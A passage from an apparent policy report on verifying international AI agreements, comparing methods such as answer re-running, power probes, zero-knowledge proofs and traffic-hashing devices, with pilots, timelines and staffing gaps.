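### Demonstrations and designs

| Method | Stage reached by late 2026 | Cost | Main gap |
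|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running answers (Karvonen and colleagues) | Working software | Nothing extra for the company, while inspectors repeat a sample | Needs a guarded copy of a closed model |
| Power probes (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Trials on one type of chip | A probe on each monitored chip, probably with staff on site | No trial on a large site or against an operator who adapts |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (Xia and colleagues) | Working software for small and medium-sized models | About 1,000 times the original computing for light fine-tuning | Far too slow for frontier training |
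| Devices that hash all traffic (Cankaya and colleagues) | Design | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration | Nobody has built or attacked a complete device |
| Data centre that both sides have verified (Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*) | Proposal | A major investment | Needs a site and equipment both sides trust |

Two pilots could soon fill some of the gaps. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is combining network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted instruments to racks of older H100 chips and let a government-funded team try to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures, which should make its results more credible than a developer's own. In their account from mid-2026, the companies report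 no results from either pilot.

Harack and colleagues estimate that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume pessimistically that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, that AI methods improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Their plan needs special-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years.

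*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, also predicts that technical verification will become possible. It covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and warns that states could probably evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. If governments had begun a serious five-year effort when these two studies appeared, it would end in 2030, but small research groups and companies have done most of the work so far.

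MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a strong reason to want a verifiable halt. But it concedes that power and network monitoring are hard to secure against a determined cheat, especially as developers learn to train models with less computing power and across more sites. It also doubts that current tests can measure what the most capable models can do. If the tests are poor, proving that a company deployed the model it tested will do little to reassure a rival.

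The shortage of people may delay the work as much as the technical problems. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers and company representatives largely agreed on a first system, which would combine devices outside the chips with a closed cluster for checking. They found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. Several Chinese researchers have since written about it with Shih and colleagues, but Chinese engineers will also have to test the instruments for Beijing to believe the readings.
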